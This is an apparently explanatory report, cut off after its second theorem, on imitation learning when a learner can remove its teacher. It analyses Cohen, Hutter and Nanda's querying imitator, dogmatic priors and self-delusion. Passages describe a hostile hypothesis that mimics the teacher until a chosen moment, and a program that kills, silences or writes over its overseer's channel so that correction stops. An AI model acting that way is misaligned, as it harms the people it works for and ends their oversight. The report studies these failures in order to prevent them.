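# Can a learning agent stay safe when its own actions can eliminate the teacher it learns from?

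## What does it mean for a learner to remove its own teacher?

Imitation learning is machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying someone who already knows how. The program records what a teacher does in many situations, fits a rule that predicts the teacher's choices, and then acts on that rule. Engineers have used the method for self-driving cars, helicopters and robot arms, and a language model trained to continue human text is a similar kind of imitator. Some designs also let the program ask the teacher questions while it works. In either case, the teacher is the only source of correction, and most of the theory assumes she will remain available. A learner with enough control over its surroundings can make her unavailable through its own actions.

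Imagine a technician working alone on the night shift at a cold-storage plant that uses ammonia as its refrigerant. A control program copies the way she sets the valves and compressors, and it handles a little more of the routine each week. When it can't predict her next move with confidence, it rings a bell and she makes the setting herself. One badly placed relief valve vents into the control room. She never opens it, but the program can. If it does, the ammonia kills her, the compressors keep running, and nobody is left to answer the bell.

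This report calls the person the teacher and the program the learner, or the imitator when it only copies her. Removal means any event after which the teacher can no longer give true answers. Death is the clearest example, but a stroke, a cut cable or an intruder at her keyboard would also count.

### The terms

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives definitions that fit the plant closely, because nothing in its setting ever starts over. At each time step, the teacher or the learner chooses an action, an observation follows, and a marker q records who chose (q = 1 for the teacher, q = 0 for the learner). The history is the list of all these entries so far, which in the plant is the log up to this minute. A policy gives the probability of each action after each possible history ("on a high-pressure alarm, shut compressor 2 nine times in ten"). The environment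 gives the probability of each observation after each history and action ("pressure falls within a minute of a shutdown, 99 times in 100"). A query, which in the plant is the bell, is a step at which the learner lets the teacher choose the action and learns from the choice.

The learner starts with a set of hypotheses about the teacher's policy and a prior weight w(π) on each. The posterior is the set of weights after it has updated on the data:

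w(π | history) ∝ w(π) × the product, over every past step k with q = 1, of π(action at k | history before k)

Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight. Under the first, the technician shuts compressor 2 on an alarm with probability 0.9, and under the second, with probability 0.3. The bell rings for two alarms, and she shuts it both times. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under the first hypothesis and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 under the second, so the weights move to 90% and 10%. The program learns about her only from her own actions, so steps at which it acted by itself don't affect the weights.

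The proofs depend mainly on two assumptions. The first, realizability, means that the teacher's true policy is among the hypotheses. If she shuts the compressor sooner on cold nights, some hypothesis must account for the temperature. Cohen and colleagues can make the set very large, for example by including every program that computes a policy in linear time and giving longer programs less weight, but they concede that the assumption will fail in many practical settings. Its failure can limit a learner even where everything restarts. In *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, Li and Zhang construct a case without realizability in which no learner that picks its policies from the original set can bring its average excess error down to zero.

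Fairness, the other assumption, means that an action has the same effects whether the learner or the teacher chose it. For example, the vent releases the same ammonia whoever operates it. The formal definition also requires that the teacher's policy not depend on the record of who chose each action.

A trap is a situation the learner cannot leave and where good outcomes are no longer possible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and, as with the vent valve, the learner cannot tell before trying an action which result it will bring.

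### Restarts

Theorists of imitation learning have mostly studied episodes, where each run lasts T steps and then everything resets before the next run. Their main concern in this setting has been that small errors compound.

Suppose a classifier trained to copy the teacher picks the wrong action with probability ε, averaged over the situations the teacher encounters. Over T steps, the chance that the copy departs from the teacher's choices is at most Tε. Once it departs, it may reach situations that no demonstration covers and go wrong at every remaining step, with a penalty of up to 1 per step and T in total. Multiplying the two gives an expected extra penalty of at most T²ε. With T = 1,000 and ε = 1 in 10,000, the copy departs from the teacher in at most one run in ten, yet the expected extra penalty can approach 100 out of a possible 1,000. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction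 of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate this bound from earlier work by two of them and note that it is tight, meaning that plain copying does this badly on some problems.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In the first round, the teacher acts and the learner fits a policy to her choices. In later rounds, the learner acts, sometimes sharing control with her, and she labels each situation it got into with the action she would have taken. The learner then refits its policy to all the data collected so far. Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. Roboticists still use it, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a standard method against compounding errors.

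This kind of interactive correction changes the bound to uTε, where ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it encounters and u is the most extra cost that one wrong action can add if the teacher takes over from the next step. If the teacher can correct the mistake within a few steps, a condition called recoverability, u stays constant however long the run, and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to Tε. With the numbers above and u = 2, the bound falls from 100 to 0.2.

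To compute u, we let the teacher act from the state that the mistake produced, but after the vent opens, the teacher in that state is dead. We can still define her policy there, since a function can be defined on any state, but it no longer describes anyone's behaviour. If nothing good can happen afterwards, u is as large as the number of steps left, and the bound returns to T²ε. Ross and colleagues allow for that worst case, but their algorithm, DAgger, does not allow for the loss of the labels. It needs the teacher to label every state the learner visited, including the fatal ones, so the teacher has to be outside the run. This is easy in a racing game, where the person labelling a crash is sitting at a desk.

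Later work has revised the error rates but still places the teacher outside the environment the learner acts on. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the quadratic growth comes from a particular way of training the copy. Plain copying also achieves linear growth if the learner minimises logarithmic loss, the teacher is deterministic and the same policy is used at every time step. For teachers who randomise, they find that quadratic growth is unavoidable without a further condition resembling recoverability.

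Other results point the opposite way. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues prove in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* that when the teacher is noisy, a learner that never asks can need a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the length of the run. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that in continuous control, such as moving a limb, no change of learning procedure avoids exponential compounding of errors. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that this compounding comes less from too few samples than from hypotheses that do not fit the teacher, a failure of realizability.

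So the contrast between T²ε and Tε is best seen as of historical interest, as an early explanation of why asking helps. But Foster and colleagues and Sekhari and colleagues both still work with episodes, where no mistake can lose more than the value of one episode.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the objection with two driving programs. One gets a new car after every crash, which makes its environment a restarting one, and it can apply what it learns to the next car. The other has "only one car to burn", so it may learn from its crash but can't use the lesson. If an instructor is in the passenger seat, the crash can also remove the program's teacher, whereas a restart would supply a new instructor along with the new car. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that all existing formal work on imitation assumed restarts. They allow an exception when engineers can simulate the world accurately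 enough to train the learner there and let it crash repeatedly. Their counterexample is a sales representative who deals with clients by email, since nobody can restart a client relationship or simulate what every client will want. A simulation of the plant would also need a simulated technician who answers the bell as the real one would.

Besides restarts, Plaut and colleagues list other ways that the wider theory of learning by trial and error avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some authors assume that every state is reachable from every other, so no mistake is final. Others compare the learner with a good policy only from the learner's current state. A learner that has entered Hell scores perfectly on that measure because all actions there are equally bad, and the program alone in the gassed plant would pass too.

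### Ways to represent removal

Cohen and colleagues define the teacher's policy as a function with a value at every history, and the environment can affect that function only through what the history contains. Nobody can kill the teacher in this mathematics, so anyone who wants to model her death must decide what a query returns afterwards. The paper's definitions allow at least three non-equivalent answers.

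The channel may go silent, so that when the bell rings, no action comes back and the learner records no data. Plaut and colleagues already have a symbol for an empty answer, a dummy 0 that is not a possible action, but in their model it appears only at steps when the learner did not ask, and the mentor answers every query. Silence after a query breaks that assumption. The other assumptions mostly still hold: the hypotheses still include the true policy for the choices she made while alive, the vent works the same way whether she or the learner operates it, and no false data enters the record. The posterior stays as it was on the night she died. In Cohen and colleagues' design, the learner acts by itself with some probability and otherwise defers to the teacher. If the learner's share is 0.8, the plant now has no instruction on one step in five, and an engineer has to have decided beforehand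 what happens then.

Another option is for the query to return the null action, since doing nothing is a natural default, and for the log to record it as the teacher's choice. This changes what the learner learns, because null can also be an ordinary action. Cohen and colleagues illustrate their method with a travel agent who picks restaurants for clients, and every one of the half-million hypotheses in that example predicts null when no client needs a table. In the log, a dead technician looks the same as one with nothing to do. This need not violate any formal assumption. Policies may depend on the whole history, so a policy that matches the technician until the vent opens and returns null ever after is legitimate. If the hypotheses include it, realizability holds, as do fairness and the posterior rule. But it is no longer true that an entry marked as the teacher's choice shows what the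 teacher thinks best, which was the informal reason for learning from those entries.

When the channel is captured, answers keep coming, but the learner or someone else controls them. The technician may still be alive, with an intruder locking her out or coercing her. Whether realizability still holds depends on what the hypotheses describe. If they describe the technician, the true source of the answers is now missing from the set. If they describe whatever arrives from her terminal, the source may well be in the set, and the learner can copy the intruder without violating realizability. Fairness depends on who controls the channel. An intruder who doesn't know how the program works can satisfy it, but a learner that writes its own answers will generally violate it, because Cohen and colleagues' condition amounts to requiring that the teacher have no access to the learner's internals, and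 those internals now produce the answers.

None of the three models is correct in general. A real plant might go through all of them in one night if a bell times out, a default is entered in the log, and by morning a remote operator is typing under the technician's login. Anyone who argues that such a learner is safe has to say which model they are assuming. Much of the disagreement about Cohen and colleagues' imitator, including Koen Holtman's counterexample to it, is hard to follow without knowing which model is assumed.

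### Convergence, wishes and survival

A proof that a learner "works" may show that it converges, that it converges to what the teacher would have wanted, or that the teacher is alive at the end. With restarts, treating these as the same result does little harm. In the plant, a learner can meet one of these standards and fail another.

Convergence describes only the long run, so a program that opens the vent once, in its second week, and predicts the log perfectly from then on has converged. Cohen and colleagues point out that small errors in the limit are not enough to make events unfold as they would have under the teacher; the errors have to be small over the learner's whole lifetime. They therefore prove separate theorems for their imitator, which queries the teacher when plausible hypotheses make different predictions. One theorem shows that, with high probability, the imitator's action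 probabilities approach the teacher's. Another bounds the chance of any event that would have been very unlikely had the teacher acted throughout. Only the second applies to the vent valve, and it requires fairness, which the convergence theorem does not. Its bound is also relative to the teacher's own behavior, so if the technician were careless enough to gas herself one night in fifty, there would be no reason to expect a faithful copy to do better.

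The teacher can survive even if the learner never converges. A program that rings the bell at every step keeps the technician exactly as safe as she keeps herself, but it never becomes useful without her. The learner can also behave well after the teacher is gone, if it has already learned enough. If the accident happened after the program had mastered the technician's whole routine, it could run the plant the next day just as she would have. And even if she survives, the program can learn someone else's preferences if that person takes control of the channel it learns through.

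What she would have wanted is the hardest of these to determine once she is dead. While she is alive, her choices at the bell are evidence of it. Afterwards, the phrase refers to the setting she would hypothetically choose for a plant in which she has died. She might have left a standing instruction to shut everything down and call the fire brigade. But the agent updates its posterior only on actions she took at queried steps, and she never had occasion to demonstrate that response. Several hypotheses may fit everything she did while alive but differ on what she would want after her death, and the agent can no longer query her to tell them apart.

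## Why can a Bayesian learner stay wrong for ever?

Bayes' rule changes a learner's beliefs only when the data are more probable under one hypothesis than under another. A learner that chooses its own actions also influences which data it receives. If a false belief stops it from taking the one action that would refute that belief, the error can last forever. Economists have studied this problem since at least the 1970s. The learners in their work are mostly shopkeepers and central banks, while the learner in this report is a control program.

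### Beliefs that no data contradict

A policy is self-confirming if there is a belief for which both of these conditions hold:

1. Given the belief, no other policy has a higher expected payoff. In other words, the policy is a best response to the belief.
2. The belief puts all its weight on hypotheses that give the right probabilities for everything the learner observes while it follows the policy.

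The second condition covers only the data this policy generates. If two hypotheses agree about all of that data, any division of weight between them satisfies the condition, even if they disagree completely about some other action.

A Bayesian learner can stay wrong for ever if it expects testing an alternative to lose more than it gains. Suppose half the customers who see a lamp priced at $10 buy it, so the shop takes $5 per customer. The owner believes that only 30% would buy at $12, which would bring in $3.60. In fact 45% would, for $5.40. Years of sales at $10 make his estimate of the 50% figure more precise but give him no information about demand at $12. He could test the higher price for a week, but he expects the test to lose money, and if he cares mainly about this year's profit, the small chance of finding a better price is not worth the loss. *A two-armed bandit theory of market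 pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) models the seller as a gambler facing two slot machines with unknown odds, and shows that a seller who prices optimally, given his beliefs and his impatience, is not in general certain to learn the true demand.

*Self-confirming equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines the corresponding situation for games. Each player's strategy is a best response to his beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct for the situations that actually arise in play. His beliefs about situations that never arise can be false, and repeated play never exposes the errors. Nash equilibrium, by contrast, requires correct beliefs about every situation. A single learner facing an uncertain world is the one-player case, with nature as the only opponent.

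Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2017), in *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases*, prove that if a decision maker experiments, updates by Bayes' rule and is not infinitely patient, their actions and beliefs converge with probability one to a self-confirming pair. They assume only that the decision maker's beliefs leave room for at least one model that fits the observable data. The correct belief and the best action are also self-confirming, so the decision maker may converge to them, but the result doesn't guarantee this.

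A Bayesian learner can stay wrong for ever because the feedback it gets depends on the action it takes. Battigalli and colleagues describe a gambler who bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. If he hears only whether he won, he learns from betting on green how common green is, but stays uncertain about black and yellow. If he sees the ball, every bet is equally informative and he cannot get stuck this way. They also find that a dislike of unknown odds makes the problem worse, because the gambler learns the risks of the bets he has tried and avoids the rest. They call the results "certainty traps". For a learner with a teacher, such caution can help or hurt, depending on which action is unfamiliar. In the cold-storage plant, it keeps the program away from a valve it has never touched, but it could also stop the program from ringing a bell for the first time.

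How long such errors last depends on their direction. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) simulate a learner choosing between a safe option that always yields 0 and a new option that yields +1 or −1. They measure the share of time, weighted towards the present, that the learner spends on the better option. When the learner expects an average of −0.5 from the new option but the true average is +0.5, that share is zero because the learner never tries the new option. This holds both for an impatient learner, which values next period's payoff at half of today's, and for a more patient one, which values it at nine tenths. When the expected average is −0.2 and the true one is +0.2, the share is still zero for the impatient learner but 0.506 for the patient one, because the patient learner accepts some expected losses to experiment.

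By contrast, a learner that is too optimistic gathers the evidence that corrects its mistake. If it expects +0.5 from an option whose true average is −0.5, it tries the option, loses, and in time goes back to the safe one. The losses can be considerable (the patient learner scores only 0.475).

### What Bayesian convergence promises

All of this is consistent with the theorems showing that Bayesian learners converge. Those theorems apply to AIXI, a theoretical agent that assigns some prior weight to every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected future reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) state in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that as AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of the reward that policy will bring converges to the true value with probability one. The result does not cover the reward from actions AIXI does not take.

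Suppose the program in the plant has two hypotheses, that the relief valve vents harmlessly through the roof or that it vents into the control room. Both make the same predictions for every night the valve stays shut. A program that never opens the valve can therefore predict temperatures, pressures and the technician's choices perfectly for ten years while still assigning 90% probability to the harmless vent. No test that only compares its predictions with the log would reveal the error.

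A pure forecaster does not have this problem, because its beliefs do not affect the data it receives. Solomonoff's universal predictor, which AIXI extends to action, makes only a bounded number of errors on any deterministic computable sequence. The bound depends on the prior, which depends on the reference computer used to measure program length. But switching to another reference computer changes the number of errors only by a constant, so the prior matters less as data accumulate. Leike and Hutter show that no such result can hold for AIXI, because its beliefs affect which data it receives and a bad prior can therefore keep its influence forever.

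Even the guarantee about the path taken depends on realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) defines a resting point for learners whose hypotheses may all be false. If the hypotheses include the truth, the resting point is a self-confirming equilibrium. If they do not, the learner's beliefs can also be wrong about situations it regularly encounters. Randomness does not reliably protect the learner either. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses Thompson sampling, in which the learner repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts as if that hypothesis were true. When none of the hypotheses is true, the learner can settle into either of two outcomes. In each, the learner's action supports a belief under which that action is the best choice. Chance determines which outcome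 the learner reaches.

### The dogmatic prior

The shopkeeper might discover the error with a little more patience or curiosity. But Leike and Hutter construct a prior under which a fully Bayesian agent never experiments, even though its hypotheses include every computable environment. They call it the dogmatic prior because it can make AIXI follow any ideology, however arbitrary, by leading it to expect bad consequences if it deviates.

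The setting is standard. The sets of actions and observations are finite, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later rewards so that their weights have a finite sum. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A universal mixture, written ξ, is a weighted average over all computable environments in which each has some positive weight. The theorem then reads:

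*For any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any ε > 0, there is another universal mixture ξ′ with the following property. After any history in which the agent has followed π so far, if ξ gives π a value above ε from that point on, then the next action of π is the only optimal action under ξ′.*

The proof adds one hostile environment, ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces exactly the same observations and rewards as ξ. From the first departure onwards, it pays 0 forever. The new mixture is

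ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability, so the data never shift weight between them. The weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) and that of ξ at ε/(1 + ε). Continuing with π has the same value under both, which is above ε by assumption. Leaving π earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is below ε. The agent therefore stays with π.

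With ε = 0.05, the agent gives about 95% to the hypothesis that any departure from π ruins it, so the expected value of any departure is at most about 0.048. In the plant, let π be "use last year's settings and never ring the bell". A program with this prior would not ring the bell even if it were running the plant badly, at a value of 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the technician were in the next room with the answer. Every night without ringing fits the hypothesis that ringing leads to ruin exactly as well as it fits the truth, so the program never becomes less confident in that hypothesis. It will ring only if the value it expects from its present course falls to about 0.048 or less.

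Leike and Hutter consider the dogmatic prior unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. An obvious test is to require that the reference computer behind the prior can simulate an ordinary one with a short translation program. The dogmatic prior does well on this test, because the translation needs at most log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, which is 5 bits for ε = 0.05. Translation the other way takes a longer program because it has to include a description of π, but that description is short if the dogma is simple.

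Leike and Hutter extend the construction beyond AIXI to Bayesian agents generally, provided the prior can be reweighted at will. For deterministic policies, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to any Bayesian mixture over the same class of environments. Each environment gets a twin with far more weight, which behaves identically while the agent follows the policy π and punishes every departure from it.

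Some Bayesian agents do not stay wrong for ever. An agent that cares only about the next reward learns to predict sequences correctly, because the prospect of later ruin does not affect its choices. Bayesian agents also come to act optimally in worlds where every state remains reachable from every other, if they plan further and further ahead as they age. This second result does not apply to a plant where the technician can die, because the agent cannot return to a state in which the technician is alive.

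The theorem proves that a stubborn prior exists, but doesn't estimate how often a real learner would have one. It shows that an agent won't necessarily discover the truth just because it is Bayesian and its hypotheses include the truth. To conclude that it will, we also need an assumption about its prior or its exploration. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration removes the dependence on the prior, but requires the agent to take actions that it expects to be dangerous.

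### Mistaking one's own actions for the teacher's

The failures described so far come from missing data. A learner can also go wrong by treating data as evidence when they are not. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*, and it can happen even when the teacher is present and unharmed.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A program watches many rounds and correctly learns that the box she opens contains the prize. Then the program has to play without knowing where the prize is. It imitates the expert by picking each box as often as she did overall, which amounts to tossing a coin. If it picks box 1 and treats this choice as it treated hers, it concludes that the prize must be in box 1 and predicts success with certainty, although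 the true chance is still one half.

In the expert's case, the position of the prize caused the choice, so the choice was evidence about the position. The coin toss had no such cause. Ortega and colleagues express the difference with the do-operator from the theory of causation, which marks an action as something the learner set from outside the model. Write θ for the hidden fact (here the position of the prize), a for the action and o for what the learner observes next. The two ways of updating are:

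after watching the expert: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

after acting oneself: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The second formula omits the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen the action. The learner may still learn from the results of its action, but it learns nothing from having chosen it.

The mistake can outweigh real evidence. In a second example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose machine 1 is best and a deluded learner pulls machine 3. It multiplies the odds of "3 is best" against "1 is best" by 0.6/0.1 = 6, merely because it made that choice. If the machine then pays nothing, the learner correctly multiplies the odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Overall the odds double, so the learner becomes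 more confident that machine 3 is best even after a losing pull.

Ortega and colleagues ran each kind of learner three times, with twenty pulls per run. One deluded learner pulled machine 3 nineteen times and collected five payouts, another ended up mostly pulling machine 2, and the third found the right machine. The learners that left out the extra factor tried more machines early on, and all three were mostly pulling the right one by the end. Three runs of each only illustrate the pattern, but the arithmetic above explains it. Ortega and colleagues add that the error becomes negligible when the observations make the hidden fact plain.

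Back at the plant, suppose the program has a plan X, to run the compressors at half speed overnight. It gives 0.6 to "the technician approves of X" and 0.4 to "she disapproves". If she approves, she would choose X on a given night with probability 0.9, and if she disapproves, with probability 0.1. The program rings the bell and she answers no. The answer has likelihood 0.1 under approval and 0.9 under disapproval, so the new belief in approval is

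(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 0.14

One honest answer from her is enough to overturn the plan. But suppose the program doesn't ring her, draws an action from its own model of her, happens to draw X, and updates as though she had chosen it. Its belief that she approves then rises to 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93, without any answer from her. If the same thing happens on a second night, the belief rises above 0.99.

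Cohen and colleagues' posterior rule prevents this error by leaving out the steps at which the program acted alone. The belief stays at 0.6 until the teacher answers. Ortega and colleagues do not discuss queries, but leaving out these steps has the same effect as their do-operator. It removes the probability that the teacher would have chosen an action that she did not choose.

The protection depends on an accurate record of who made each choice. If the program could write to her terminal and its own entries were marked as hers, each would count as her choice and the delusion would return in full.

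Ortega and colleagues also propose a way to train a network to avoid self-delusion. The learner acts, the expert reveals what she would have done in the same situation, and the training gives the learner a larger penalty the lower the probability it had assigned to her action. Like DAgger, this method needs an expert who can respond to situations that the learner created. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described the problem as open for cases where only recordings of the expert remain. Once the learner departs from a recorded sequence, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have followed.

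### When the teacher is gone

Suppose the program kills the technician before asking her about plan X, and her channel is silent afterwards. That silence is equally likely whether she approved of X or disapproved of it. Every later observation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the program's belief about whether she approved never changes.

| What the program records | Likelihood if she approves | Likelihood if she disapproves | Belief in approval, from 0.6 |
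|---|---|---|---|
| She answers "no" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Its own choice of X, counted as hers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.93 |
| One silent night after her death | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| A thousand silent nights after her death | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

This assumes that no other evidence about her opinion remains. A notebook, or a colleague who had heard her complain about half-speed running, could still change the program's belief, and so could a log that recorded her silence as a decision to do nothing. Without such evidence, a program that began at 0.6 and one that began at 0.9 will never agree.

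A Bayesian learner that cares about its teacher's approval, and knows that removing her would end her answers, has a reason to keep her alive at least until she has given one. Suppose X is worth +1 if she approves and −1 if she disapproves, and leaving things as they are is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Asking first and doing X only after a yes has an expected value of 0.54 − 0.04 = 0.5, so her answer is worth 0.3.

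The reason fails if asking lowers the program's payoff by more than 0.3, if the program's goal does not depend on her approval, or if the program does not know that its next action will kill her. In any of these cases, once she is dead, doing X every night is a self-confirming policy, because X is the best response to a belief of 0.6 and no observation will contradict that belief.

In ordinary under-exploration, the informative action is still available. The shopkeeper can charge $12 next spring, and if he won't, a new owner may. Fudenberg and Levine say that agents escape a self-confirming equilibrium by experimenting enough off the usual path, and in their simulations more patience can produce those experiments. Even the dogmatic agent could ring the bell at any time and find that nothing terrible happens. Once the technician has been removed, the program can be as patient and curious as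 its designers like and can try every valve in the plant, but no experiment will reveal what she thought of X. In terms of Battigalli and colleagues' urn, all bets are again equally informative, because none provides any information about her opinion.

An optimistic mistake can also do lasting harm if it leads the learner to remove its teacher. If the program wrongly believes that the relief valve is harmless, it may open the valve, and the gas sensors will then immediately show that the belief was false. In Fudenberg and Levine's simulations, the learner returns to the safe option after such a lesson, so its only loss is from the trial itself. Here, opening the valve also removes the technician, so the program can no longer correct any belief that only the technician could have corrected.

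Freezing preserves true beliefs as well as false ones. If she had said no to plan X five times, with the same likelihoods each time, the estimated probability that she approved would have been about 1 in 39,000 when she died, and the program would have left the compressors at full speed from then on. The lasting damage depends on which questions she had not yet answered.

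## How can an imitator that asks when unsure keep its teacher alive?

A learner can avoid being left with unanswered questions by asking them while the teacher is still there. Knowing when to ask is difficult, because a program that is confident but wrong has no reason to. The imitator designed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda keeps a list of plausible hypotheses about the teacher instead of relying on its overall confidence. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis on the list gives that action, and it asks the teacher with the remaining probability.

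This imitator pursues no reward, and its only beliefs are about what the technician would do. It makes no predictions about the plant and could know nothing about ammonia, so a false belief that the relief valve vents harmlessly through the roof can't mislead it.

### One step of the algorithm

Cohen and colleagues define the imitator by four calculations, which it repeats at every time step.

1. It computes the posterior weights of its hypotheses from the steps at which the teacher chose the action, by the rule given earlier.
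2. It ranks the hypotheses from heaviest to lightest and forms the top set. The n-th hypothesis gets in if its weight is at least α times the summed weight of the first n:

   w(πₙ | history) ≥ α × [w(π₁ | history) + … + w(πₙ | history)]

3. For each action a, it finds the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives to a. This is i(a), the probability with which the imitator takes a by itself.
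4. It adds up these minimum probabilities, which usually come to less than 1. The remainder, θ = 1 − Σ i(a), is the probability of a query, in which case the teacher picks the action. (From here on, θ is the query probability and no longer the hidden fact from the boxes example.)

The caution parameter α lies between 0 and 1. A smaller α lets more hypotheses into the top set, which lowers the minima and produces more queries. The top set always contains the heaviest hypothesis and at most 1/α hypotheses in total, because the n-th heaviest can have at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n. Cohen and colleagues took the idea of a minimum over the leading hypotheses from Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which describes an agent that seeks reward instead of only imitating.

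Suppose the only possible actions when the plant's high-pressure alarm sounds are to shut down the compressor or open the relief valve. The program has three hypotheses about the technician. The first, which is true, is that she always shuts down the compressor. The second is that she opens the valve one time in ten. The third is a hostile hypothesis, which predicts the teacher correctly until a chosen moment and then predicts an action that serves another goal. It makes the same predictions as the true hypothesis for every night before tonight, but tonight it gives a probability of 0.8 to her opening the valve. The prior weights are 0.1 for the true hypothesis, 0.3 for the second and 0.6 for the hostile one, and α is 0.01.

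The bell rang for last week's alarm, and she shut down the compressor. That choice had probability 1 under the truth, 0.9 under "one time in ten" and 1 under the hostile hypothesis. Multiplying these by the prior weights gives 0.1, 0.27 and 0.6, and dividing by their sum of 0.97 gives the weights in the table. The truth ranks last, but its threshold for entering the top set is only 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so the set includes all three hypotheses.

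| Hypothesis | Weight tonight | Shut down the compressor | Open the valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shuts it down (true) | 0.103 | 1 | 0 |
| Opens the valve one time in ten | 0.278 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hostile | 0.619 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lowest value, i(a) | | 0.2 | 0 |

The program shuts down the compressor by itself with probability 0.2, never opens the valve by itself, and rings the bell with probability θ = 0.8. An ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages the hypotheses' predictions by weight, would open the valve with probability 0.278 × 0.1 + 0.619 × 0.8 ≈ 0.52. An imitator that followed only the hypothesis with the most weight would open it with probability 0.8.

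If the bell rings, the technician shuts down the compressor, and the hostile hypothesis's weight falls from 0.62 to 0.26. If that hypothesis keeps making the same prediction at later alarms, it drops out of the top set after she shuts down the compressor for the fourth time. The minimum probabilities are then 0.9 and 0, so the program asks at one alarm in ten.

A hostile hypothesis causes no queries as long as it predicts her correctly, so the bell may not ring for years. But it can't make the program act on a false prediction without disagreeing with the true hypothesis, and that disagreement makes the program ask. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the paper, Cohen says that queries become infrequent but are still well-timed. The program does not need to recognise which hypothesis is hostile. In the example, the valve stayed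 shut even though the program gave the hostile hypothesis six times as much weight as the true one.

### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues test the same procedure on a toy example, in which a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients who send requests at random times. For each request, the agent answers four yes-or-no questions: whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic setting. She says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the question. A hypothesis about her is therefore a list of twelve probabilities, one for each client and question, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 hypotheses.

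A client quits for good if the restaurants she has been sent fit some other set of tastes more than 100 times better than her own. A client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after one restaurant without one. So the agent in this example can permanently lose clients, although she is never in danger herself.

Cohen and colleagues set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the imitator for 2¹⁵ = 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. It made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run, and no client ever quit. The imitator only has something to ask when a client requests a table, which happens at three steps in eight on average, or about 12,300 times per run. The agent therefore had to handle about 4% of the requests herself.

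The small α makes the imitator very cautious early on. At step 1,000 of one run, the leading hypothesis about one client gives a probability of 2/9 to "star and photogenic, but neither vegetarian nor unfamiliar". A rival hypothesis with about a four-millionth of the leader's weight gives it 1/9. The rival is still in the top set, so the imitator recommends this combination without asking the agent with probability 1/9. I worked out the other combinations from the weights that Cohen and colleagues print for that step. Together they give a probability of θ ≈ 0.63 that the imitator would refer this client's next request to the agent, even though it has almost no doubt about which hypothesis is best.

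The hypotheses included the agent's true policy by construction, and there were few enough to search in full. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that Bayesian methods that model the world have two tricky requirements. The prior must contain the true model or an approximation to it, and the posterior must be tractable to compute. Cohen and colleagues' imitator has the same requirements, although it models the teacher instead of the world.

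### Five theorems

The theorems all assume realizability. Let w be the prior weight of the teacher's true policy, |A| the number of actions, and E the event that the true policy is in the top set at every step. One constant appears repeatedly:

s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

**Theorem 1: queries become rarer.** The expected value of θ³, summed over all time steps, is at most s.

The number of queries can still be infinite. If θ shrank like 1/√t, for example, the sum of θ would diverge while the sum of θ³ stayed finite. But θ can't stay above any fixed positive level forever.

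The cube arises because the imitator sees the teacher's choice only when it queries. Cohen and colleagues first consider a forecaster that sees every outcome. They show that a weighted average of its leading hypotheses converges to the truth, and that any single hypothesis with more than a share α of that average must converge too. The squared disagreement among the leading hypotheses therefore has a finite sum. The imitator queries with probability θ, so the square is multiplied by a further θ, which makes a cube.

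**Theorem 2: the truth stays in the top set.** The probability of E is at least 1 − α/w.

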